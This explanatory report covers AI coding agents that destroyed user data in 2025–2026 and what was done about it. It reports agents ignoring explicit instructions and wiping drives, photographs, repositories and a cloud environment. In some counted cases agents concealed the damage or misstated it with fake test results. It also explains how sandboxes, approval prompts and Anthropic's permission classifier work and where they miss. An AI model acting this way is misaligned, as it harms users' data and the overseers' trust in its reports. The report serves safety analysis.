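Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around an agent, on November 18, 2025, and advertised it to professionals and hobbyists. Within weeks it had erased a drive belonging to a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, whom The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) calls Tassos M. He knew a little web programming and wanted a tool for rating photographs and sorting them into folders by rating.

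To restart the app, he had to clear its cache, a folder of temporary files that the software can rebuild, so he asked the agent to do it. According to Agentpedia, a small site about coding agents, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` also removes everything inside it, and `d:\` is the top level of drive D.

`rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin. Its `/q` option only suppresses the question "Are you sure?", so leaving it out would have given Tassos a chance to say no but no way to get the files back afterward. Many retellings wrongly blame `/q` for skipping the Recycle Bin, a claim that came from the agent's own explanation, quoted in Fudzilla (2025).

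It is less clear how a request about one folder turned into a command about a drive. Adversa AI gives the intended path as `D:\ETSY 2025\Antigravity Projects\Image Selector\client\node_modules\.vite` and says that, because the path was not in quotation marks, its spaces cut it off after `D:\`. But spaces alone cannot explain the loss, because the first one comes after "ETSY" and a cut there would leave `D:\ETSY`.

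Adversa AI also reports that the agent sent the command through two nested Windows shells and that the inner quotation marks were lost on the way. A later case suggests how this could have led to the deletion. Many programming languages put a backslash before a quotation mark that is part of the text, but the older Windows shell does not, and a backslash on its own means the top level of the current drive. If the agent was working on drive D, a stray backslash would have been enough to wipe it. This is conjecture, and the published versions of the command name the drive explicitly.

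Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking. On Reddit, he accepted part of the blame but also faulted the company for building a tool with no guard against an obviously catastrophic command. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports his complaint that nothing during setup suggested using a container or taking any other precaution.

Tassos ran the recovery program Recuva, which found none of his images or videos, according to Fudzilla. Windows Central describes the contents of the drive as gone forever, but The Register reports that he had copies of most of the files on another drive. He permanently lost only what he had not copied, and he did not say how much that was.

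Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating. Adversa AI says that Tassos sent Google his logs and that by December 9 Google had released a Secure Mode, which stopped commands from running automatically and confined the agent to the project folder. Nothing on Google's forum links such a mode to his case, though users there later discuss a Strict Mode that works similarly.

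Users kept reporting the same failure on that forum. Their reports are unconfirmed, and staff mostly replied that they would investigate. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Moe quotes an agent that tried to delete one folder with `rd /s /q`, a shorter form of the same command, and removed the whole web app. Moe blames Claude, which users can choose as the model inside Antigravity. If Moe is right, the failure is not limited to Google's models.

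In *Antigravity Delete My C*, Alves reports losing drive C twice in about two months, on two different computers. The first time, a recovery program returned some 500,000 files without their names, and Alves gave up on them. They included the recovery phrases for a cryptocurrency wallet, which the owner needs to reach the money. The second time, the agent also deleted the project's Git folders, so Alves couldn't restore the project from recent commits.

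*CRITICAL BUG*, the latest report, concerns an incident on July 21, 2026. The user had told the agent to stop a download job, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent then, by its own account, ran `rmdir /s /q \` and wiped the user's files from drive C. In the first post, the user described decades of files as unrecoverable. The user later wrote that most of them had been synchronized to the cloud and were restored, although Windows had to be completely reinstalled.

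It is unclear which safeguard failed. In the first post, the user blamed automatic execution, which they believed was the default. In the later post, they said they had begun accepting approval prompts without reading them because the job had run smoothly for so long. Other forum members replied that Antigravity asks for approval before it runs a command, and that anyone who automates the approval must accept the result.

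Users who lose data this way have little claim on the vendor. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) that OpenAI's business terms and Anthropic's commercial terms from mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. That amount may compensate for an afternoon of lost work but not for the loss of a whole project.

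### Sandboxes that were off or missing

A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have stopped almost all of these deletions, regardless of which stray character the command contained. Both Anthropic and Google added such a sandbox during this period, but neither turned it on for everyone.

gentic.news' *Claude Code's File-Deletion Track Record Spurs Community Safety Guide*, an AI-generated article, dates Claude Code's sandbox to October 20, 2025, the day before Wolak filed his report, and describes it as opt-in. If the date is right, all three users could have had the protection. They would have needed to know about it and to switch it on, and the people most likely to do so are those who already distrust the agent.

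Antigravity's sandbox did not cover the operating system on which Tassos lost his drive. According to Google's documentation from the time of the sandbox's release, quoted in DeepakNess's *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, the feature was off by default and worked only on macOS, with Linux support to follow. DeepakNess welcomed it as badly needed, but an update to the post reports that the sandbox kept prompting for a change to a folder's ownership and that DeepakNess was turning it off.

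Strict Mode turns the sandbox on automatically. From version 1.21.6, the agent could not run any commands for some Windows users because the sandbox did not support their system. In the forum thread *Error executing cascade step*, several of them solved the problem by turning Strict Mode off. One user who could not get around the error pasted each command into the shell by hand and reported the output back to the agent. That user complained of no longer being able to leave the agent alone and do other work.

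The thread also shows how Antigravity decided which commands to run unattended. One user tried to get around the error by instructing the agent never to set a field called `SafeToAutoRun` to true, which means the model was filling in that field for its own commands. Adversa AI reports that the field was set to true for the command that wiped drive D. A model that has misjudged a command's target will also misjudge whether the command is safe, so its own label adds little protection.

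Google continued to adjust these settings. In *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a staff member told Joseph that version 2.1.1, released on June 22, 2026, made the agent ask before touching certain sensitive folders if Strict Mode was on. In another thread, *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a user complained that a fresh installation still started in "Full access", and that the setting to run commands only in the sandbox sometimes reverted to running them all. Nobody from Google confirmed either point there. If they are accurate, some users who believed they had a sandbox were working without one.

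### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down after engineers there used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that report, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

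| | The Financial Times account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
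| Why nothing stopped it | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | Faulty access controls, which could cause the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Other incidents | A second outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of its AI tools | No second event at AWS |

The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in a region in mainland China. It was small by Amazon's standards. The Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who called the incidents small "but entirely foreseeable".

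The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon told the newspaper it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which concedes that they were, and it does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false, but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the disagreement is about which part of the company it happened in.

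Amazon is right that the role made the deletion possible, and that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But the role alone did not cause the deletion. The Financial Times's sources say that Kiro chose to respond to a problem in a live system by deleting the system and rebuilding it. Engineers sometimes repair cloud systems this way, so the choice was not necessarily absurd. A colleague might have questioned it, but nobody was required to consult one.

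Amazon also points out that Kiro by default requests authorization before every action, so somebody either approved this one or had changed the default. The AWS employee's remark that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" makes the second more likely but does not prove it.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and added staff training. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That inference seems weak, since a company would also want a second reviewer after a purely human mistake. The change does show that one engineer and an agent had previously been able to alter a live system without anyone else's consent. Neither side mentions lost data, and the service came back. Adversa AI says that engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and templates, but does not make clear how it knows.

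The argument resumed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the staff meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders cannot settle such disputes, because the company that sells the agent also holds the logs. Amazon's engineers reached the public only through anonymous remarks to a newspaper, so there is no full account of the kind a customer like Lemkin can publish.

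### Family photographs and a mailbox

By early 2026, people were giving the same abilities to agents for non-programming work. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January. Shortly afterward, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, used it to tidy his wife's desktop. According to Docker, whose account is the only detailed one, he gave permission to delete only temporary Office files, but the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

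The agent deleted the photographs through the terminal, so they never went to the Trash. Davidov got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and he noticed in time. He had limited what the agent could delete with a sentence in his request, much like Lemkin's code freeze, but the agent had access to more files than that sentence allowed it to delete. Docker doesn't mention any change Anthropic made in response.

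Hua and colleagues mention in passing that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts, deleted emails belonging to a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. They do not report whether the emails were recovered. The usual explanation is that the director had told the agent to wait for approval, but the harness dropped this instruction when it summarized a long history. Zhong and colleagues had found the same mechanism in coding agents. An approval rule enforced by the harness would still have applied after the summary, because it does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

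### What recurred after July and what was new

Most of these losses began when a user asked an agent to do a routine chore, such as cleaning up a repository, clearing a cache, removing working folders or tidying a desktop. Gupta's request to rename a folder was similarly routine. These cleanup tasks call for deletion, so an agent that runs `rm` or `rmdir` appears to be doing its job, and a filter that blocked those commands altogether would make it useless for the task.

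Instructions without enforcement also kept failing. Adversa AI describes a case from December 2025 in which a developer put Cursor's agent in Plan Mode, which is meant to prevent it from acting, and added "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged this and then deleted about 70 files, which the developer could restore because Git had tracked them. A Cursor employee confirmed a serious bug in the mode. Lemkin had asked Replit for this kind of mode in July.

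The damage reached further than it had in July, though Adversa AI lists a June 2025 report in which Cursor's agent, running without approval prompts, failed to delete some old files and then deleted everything on the developer's machine. A sandbox would not have protected Gupta's files, which were inside the project folder. The home directories and drives were outside the projects, so a restriction that Codex already applied on Apple computers in its Full Auto setting would have protected them. The photographs are closer to Gupta's case, because an agent must be able to change what is on a desktop to tidy it. In Kiro's case, the relevant limit was the engineer's role in the cloud, which a sandbox on a laptop does not control.

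This makes the period weaker evidence for iterative deployment than Replit's repair of its databases. Replit changed its service for every customer, while Anthropic and Google built a suitable protection but left each user to find it and put up with its faults. The tilde error appeared in two companies' products, and reports of `rmdir` wiping drives continued for months after Google had learned of the first one. Tassos, Davidov and the user who lost drive C in July 2026 recovered most of their files from copies made for other reasons. Nothing their agents' makers had changed by then helped with the recovery.

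## The first counts of irreversible actions and unrecoverable losses, early 2026

Individual cases show how an agent can destroy data, but not how often it happens. The first attempts to count appeared in early 2026. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files and found that 40 percent of the harms with a known outcome were unrecoverable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million tool calls, of which only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. The two results seem hard to reconcile.

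### 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 were issues users had filed on GitHub, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since a popular tool with a busy public bug tracker will collect more complaints.

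The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They then read 100 reports by hand to define finer categories, and an AI agent used these to label all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest, and adjusted the definitions as they went.

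The harm in the 207 incidents and exploits was overwriting in 44 percent of cases, deletion in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. In typical cases of overwriting, an agent replaces a source file with a placeholder or cuts a file to zero bytes. A guard that checks only for deletion commands would miss these cases.

In 42 percent of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets. Agents often have a good reason to work outside that folder, because programs keep their settings in the home directory and package managers install into shared folders. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted the user's settings file and then deleted it, along with every server configuration and access token in it.

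Among reports that made the outcome clear, 40 percent, or at most 83 cases, involved unrecoverable losses. The 40 percent consists of 23 percent in which the owner lost everything affected and 17 percent with a partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git. Another 31 percent were easy to repair, and 29 percent took substantial effort.

It probably overstates how often a harmful error is permanent. People who lose years of documents have more reason to write about it than people who restore a file with one Git command. People also tend to write soon after the loss, when they may wrongly believe that nothing can be saved, as Lemkin did for a day. Losses that nobody notices go unreported, which creates some bias in the other direction, but it seems unlikely to be as large.

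The figures on who noticed the damage have the same problem, because collected complaints are unlikely to include many cases that users never noticed. Among the cases where this was known, users noticed immediately in 83 percent and later in 10 percent. In the other 8 percent, the affected user never found out, and the cases are known only because security researchers reported them.

The reports are more informative about how agents behaved afterward, because users could report damage that the agent hadn't disclosed. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21 percent it recognized the harm and apologized, and in the other 11 percent it misstated what had happened, for example by producing fake test results or inventing recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, though the reports don't establish intent. Either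 way, a final message that mentions no problem is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues traced causes across all 290 reports. A report can have several, so the counts overlap.

| Source of the failure | Reports | Forms it took |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Guards that failed (147); fixed rules that did not suit the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | A wrong action (130); an instruction not followed (56); an attacker's instruction followed (21) |
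| User | 105 | Approval of everything in advance (80); approval of a prompt that did not show the effect (31) |

When the model took a wrong action, it had often misread a simple request. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 28 reports of ignored instructions, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the harness shortened a long session, while in 38 it was still in the input.

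In 77 reports, the largest group of guard failures, agents used the shell to get around a rule on the built-in tools. Filters that judged a command by its wording contributed to 52 reports, and poorly fitting sandboxes to 41. Rules that are too strict can also lead to a loss. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

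The table does not show that harnesses are more to blame than models. Its counts include the 83 weaknesses, and flaws that have not yet harmed anyone are usually in a program's guards. Most of the reports also come from GitHub issues, where people tell a harness's developers what the harness should have stopped. A loss generally requires both a model error and a missing guard, and which one a researcher calls the cause depends partly on which looks fixable.

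Users had approved everything in advance, in full-access mode, in 80 reports, a little over a quarter. Even allowing for reports that don't mention the setting, this was common but far from universal. Attackers' instructions played a part in only 21 reports.

A later count also found that most harmful incidents involved no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 reports about agents of all kinds, checked them against the most detailed source available, and found 199 that met their criteria. Of these, 72 had caused harm in actual use, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The checking also gives an idea of how reliable such reports are, since they had to correct 76 of the 253 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that the sources contradicted.

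### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues concluded that neither the user nor the agent can reliably tell what a command will do to the files, and that no existing guard reliably prevents or reverses the damage. They proposed moving the protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files and handles every program's access to them. The filesystem receives the actual deletion, whereas a filter can check only the command's wording.

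They built such a filesystem for Linux, called YoloFS. It sits on top of the computer's ordinary filesystem, and the agent's commands can reach files only through it. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion and hides the file from the agent, but leaves the original in place. When a command changes a file, YoloFS applies the change to a copy. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of everything added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

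YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command affected. If the agent finds something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned attempt stays in the record, so the user can inspect it and the agent can restore it if abandoning it was a mistake.

Reading a secret can't be undone like this, so YoloFS has to stop it beforehand. Each file or folder can have a rule that allows access, denies it, or prompts the user when a command tries to open it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The build command looks routine, but the component tries to read the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines, and to change the shell's settings. YoloFS then asks the user about the key by name. The change to the settings is only pending, and the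 agent can reverse it.

The researchers tested this by giving Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, with no hint to look for trouble. For example, a formatting tool also deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects, Claude Code could have found the problem before running the command by reading one short script. In others, the harmful code was several layers of scripts down or in a compiled program. A second test checked whether the protection interfered with ordinary work, using 112 routine jobs that were each a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file.

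| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User decisions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent reversed 8; 3 left for the user to reject | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 damaged; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked to leave the sandbox in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 damaged; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 9 damaged; 2 commands never ran | 75% | 2.2 |

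Codex asked about the command without saying what it would damage, so it's unclear whether a user would have refused. The comparison between Claude Code with and without YoloFS is the cleanest, because the model and the harness were the same. The model left the damage in place in ten projects, but reversed it in eight once it could see a list of affected files. Much of these agents' apparent carelessness may therefore come from a lack of information.

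In the three remaining projects, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original folder, and Claude treated this as a normal part of deployment. YoloFS kept the original, but no person took part in the test, so it doesn't show that a user would have caught what Claude accepted. The table's count of user decisions also leaves out the final review. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing README stood out. After a real build that touches thousands of files, the list of changes may be as tiring to read as the approval prompts it replaces.

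YoloFS also can't take back a secret that a command has already read with permission, and it has no control over databases on other machines, cloud services or anything else an agent reaches over a network. Zhong and colleagues say that their principles could apply to those systems, but someone would have to build the equivalent for each. YoloFS could have saved a wiped home directory on a Linux machine, but it could not have saved Lemkin's database or prevented the Kiro outage. It also doesn't run on the Macs and Windows computers where several of the worst losses happened.

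### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic studied ordinary use by drawing a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' agents send requests to Claude. For each call, Claude read the surrounding conversation and judged how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working, whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

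Claude classified 0.8 percent of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found that 73 percent of all calls involved a person in some way and 80 percent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Most calls were low-risk, but the riskier groups included deploying fixes to live web applications, as in the Kiro case.

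Anthropic acknowledges that these figures have limits. Privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications, which they validated on internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Several of the riskiest groups looked like security evaluations, and a trading agent's orders may never have reached a market.

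Judging reversibility is even harder, because a conversation rarely shows whether a deleted folder had another copy. A classifier can count too few or too many irreversible actions, depending on whether it assumes a backup exists. The 0.8 percent figure is best read as a rough indication that such actions are uncommon. It covers every kind of agent, but only those built on Claude. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, an agent that makes hundreds of small edits also counts for far more than one that sends a single email.

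### Less approval, more interruption

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

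Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, though Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each step. The increase is also modest. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without interrupting.

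Human supervision was also less common on more complex tasks. In the API sample, Claude classified 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks as having a person involved, compared with 67 percent on the most complex.

Some outside evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. Anthropic also reported that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and presented this as a form of oversight. But Baumann and colleagues found such questions in only about 3 percent of Claude Code turns, fewer than the interruptions. Developers who publish their logs are an unusual group, which may explain the difference, but the result makes it harder to count on an agent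 to stop at the right moment.

Interrupting is a good way to supervise work that can be undone. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong module, a user who stops it after a minute loses only that minute of work. Interrupting helps much less with irreversible actions, because a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for the great majority of actions, but the argument is weaker for the 0.8 percent that are irreversible, because a user who steps in afterward can't undo them.

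### How 0.8 percent and 40 percent fit together

The two percentages are shares of different things. Anthropic measured how many of all tool calls, nearly all of them uneventful, were irreversible. Zhong and colleagues measured how many cases ended in permanent loss among those that had gone wrong badly enough for someone to write about them. Similarly, a tiny share of car journeys ends in a crash, while a large share of the crashes reported in newspapers involves an injury.

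Neither figure can be derived from the other. Suppose agents complete a million sessions and damage someone's files in 100 of them. If 40 percent of those cases are unrecoverable, there are 40 permanent losses. If agents damage files in 10,000 sessions instead, the same 40 percent means 4,000 permanent losses. A reader of the reports alone couldn't tell which was true.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) show in *The Agent Incident Registry* how much such a share depends on what a catalog contains. Their registry holds 487 records of agent failures and security flaws. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 24 percent involved real harm to someone. When they removed the ten largest sources, several of which mostly publish security research, the share rose to 40 percent. They warn against reading their percentages as the risk of using an agent, since the registry doesn't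 count the uses in which nothing went wrong.

### From one call to a whole session

A chance of 0.8 percent per call sounds negligible, but agents make many calls. If each call independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance that a session of 200 calls contains at least one irreversible action is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^200 = 1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 0.80

or about 80 percent, and the expected number is 1.6. Two hundred calls is long for a session but not extraordinary. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, puts a typical session at around four turns with some ten actions each, and a single turn sometimes exceeds 100. Baumann and colleagues logged 2 million tool calls, which works out to an average of about 110 per session. The same formula gives 27 percent for 40 calls and 59 percent for 110.

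This calculation assumes that the calls in a session are independent, but they all serve the same task, and some tasks involve many irreversible actions while others involve none. Suppose 2 percent of sessions belong to agents that answer customers' email, 40 percent of the calls in those sessions send a message, and no other session contains an irreversible action. The overall share is still 0.8 percent (2 percent of 40 percent), but only 2 percent of sessions contain an irreversible action, instead of 80 percent.

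If sessions are 200 calls long, an average of 0.8 percent of calls being irreversible could mean that anywhere from 0.8 percent to 100 percent of sessions include an irreversible action. The share would be 0.8 percent if some sessions consisted entirely of irreversible actions and the rest had none. Spreading the actions as evenly as possible would put one or two in every session. Anthropic can't narrow this range from its API sample because it has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same session.

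Harmful errors also cluster, and for these there is experimental evidence. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline, each in two versions that differed only in whether they contained the hazard given as the cause in the report. In their version of the Replit case, the agent has to fix a broken search in an application whose tests run on the production database. Running the tests to check the fix wipes the production records. Current models wiped them in about half of the sessions. In the other version, the tests used a temporary database, and all 15 sessions left the records intact. Across 108 such reconstructions, five models caused the harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it.

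The risk in these experiments comes mainly from the agent's environment. Multiplying an average risk per call by the number of calls therefore greatly overstates the danger for someone whose tests use a disposable database and understates it for someone whose tests use the real one, who also faces the same danger again the next day.

Irreversible actions are usually harmless, as most emails to customers are. Even a command that looks destructive may be fine. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents at one company that deleted tables from production systems while their approval prompts were off. The tables were temporary, the developers had just created them and meant to rebuild them, and no production data was lost. But nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table instead. Conversely, many of the harms that Zhong and colleagues collected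 began with an ordinary file edit, which a classifier could reasonably call reversible. The 80 percent is thus an estimate of how often a long session might include an action that can't be undone, whether or not anyone would want to undo it.

### The missing rate

Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended would want to know how often a session ends in an unrecoverable loss. That rate is the share of sessions in which the agent does harm, multiplied by the share of those harms that are permanent. Zhong and colleagues give a biased estimate of the second share and no estimate of the first, and Anthropic measured neither.

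*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to counting irreversible actions by coding agents. It analyzes 20,574 real sessions from public code repositories, using a language model to find each point where a developer objected to something the agent had done. This produced 16,118 episodes. In 90.5 percent of them, developers lost only effort and trust, and in 8.4 percent the agent had damaged something that was easy to repair. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 percent, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another, an agent finalized a release without permission.

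Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, the 400,000 sessions in Anthropic's later sample would include roughly 210 cases. The rate is uncertain, though, because a model labeled the severity of each episode, and its labels matched those of human experts only 64 percent of the time. For another 0.9 percent of episodes, around 150, the logs had too little information to judge how bad the damage was. If a tenth of those were serious, the count would more than double. But "hard to reverse" includes damage that somebody eventually repaired, so fewer than 11 of the 11 counted episodes may have been permanent losses.

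Tang and colleagues also confirm that failures tend to follow one another, so an average over all repositories is a poor guide to any one of them. The chance that a developer objected to something in a session was 52 percent if they had objected in the previous session in the same repository, and 34 percent if they had not.

The worst losses are the least likely to appear in this kind of data. Nearly three quarters of the sessions came from a tool that saves its logs in a folder inside the project. An agent that wiped the project or the home directory would also have wiped the log, unless the developer had already uploaded it. Companies that run coding agents could count deletions per session from their own records, but they can't see whether the owner had a backup. Owners can find out, but they usually report a deletion publicly only when they had no backup.

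## Automatic checks replace approval prompts, March to October 2026

An approval prompt protects files only if the user reads it and is willing to refuse. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. By August the share was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model, called a permission classifier, reviews each proposed tool call in place of the user and blocks those it finds dangerous or unauthorized. Auto mode started in March as an option and became the default for most subscribers in August. Nearly all the evidence that it is safer than approval prompts comes from studies that Anthropic ran or commissioned and published itself.

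### Approval fatigue

Most commands a coding agent proposes are safe, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic accepts this, but points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people review permission requests less carefully, although it may also arise because plans give people more to disagree with, such as the choice of design.

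Many users took steps to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62 percent had either used full-access mode, which shows no prompts, or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in full-access mode.

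Approvals can become the rubber stamp that Shavit and colleagues had feared. Claude Code prompted users for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, usually while they were thinking about something else. Nearly every command was harmless, so reading it carefully almost never changed the user's decision.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode decides whether to check a tool call based on what the call could damage. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files, search the code or update the agent's to-do list, run immediately. The built-in editing tools can also change files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those changes through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and calls to other services.

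The exemption for edits keeps the agent fast, since most of what it does is edit source code. The exemption also relies on Git to undo bad edits, which is not entirely safe because an edit can overwrite uncommitted work.

While auto mode is on, a user's own permission rules still apply if they are narrow, such as one that allows a code formatter. Claude Code suspends very broad rules, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

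The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it flags the call, the model receives the same text again and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

Both stages use the same criteria. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending data to outsiders, weakening security settings and skipping the review process on shared systems. By default, the classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, but a company can add its own servers. The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, not how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is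 supposed to evaluate the script's contents.

The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorized the action, which is harder. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project that nobody needed any more. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

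The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the output of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier therefore has no record of what the agent found. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

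When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. An agent working overnight can therefore usually continue after a mistaken block with one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

### The March results

Anthropic first tried the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, to see how often it blocked ordinary work. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the calls. The second stage cleared most of those, so the two together blocked 0.4 percent, or about 40 calls.

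The more important test used 52 real actions that Anthropic calls "overeager", in which Claude had been trying to help but had gone beyond what the user authorized. Employees had refused some of them at the time, and others came to light in later reviews. The full system let 17 percent of them through, or about nine, while the first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent. The second stage checks only the calls that the first has flagged and can release them, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. A third test used 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company, and the full system missed 5.7 percent of them.

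Nine misses in 52 actions are too few to give a precise miss rate. The 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from 9.4 to 29.7 percent. The estimate may also be too low, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on these same actions and used them to choose which text the classifier should see, and a system usually does better on the cases used to design it. The set also leaves out every overeager action that nobody noticed.

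In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on a shared server. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. This weakness matters because vague requests to clean something up had led to most of the deletions of the previous winter.

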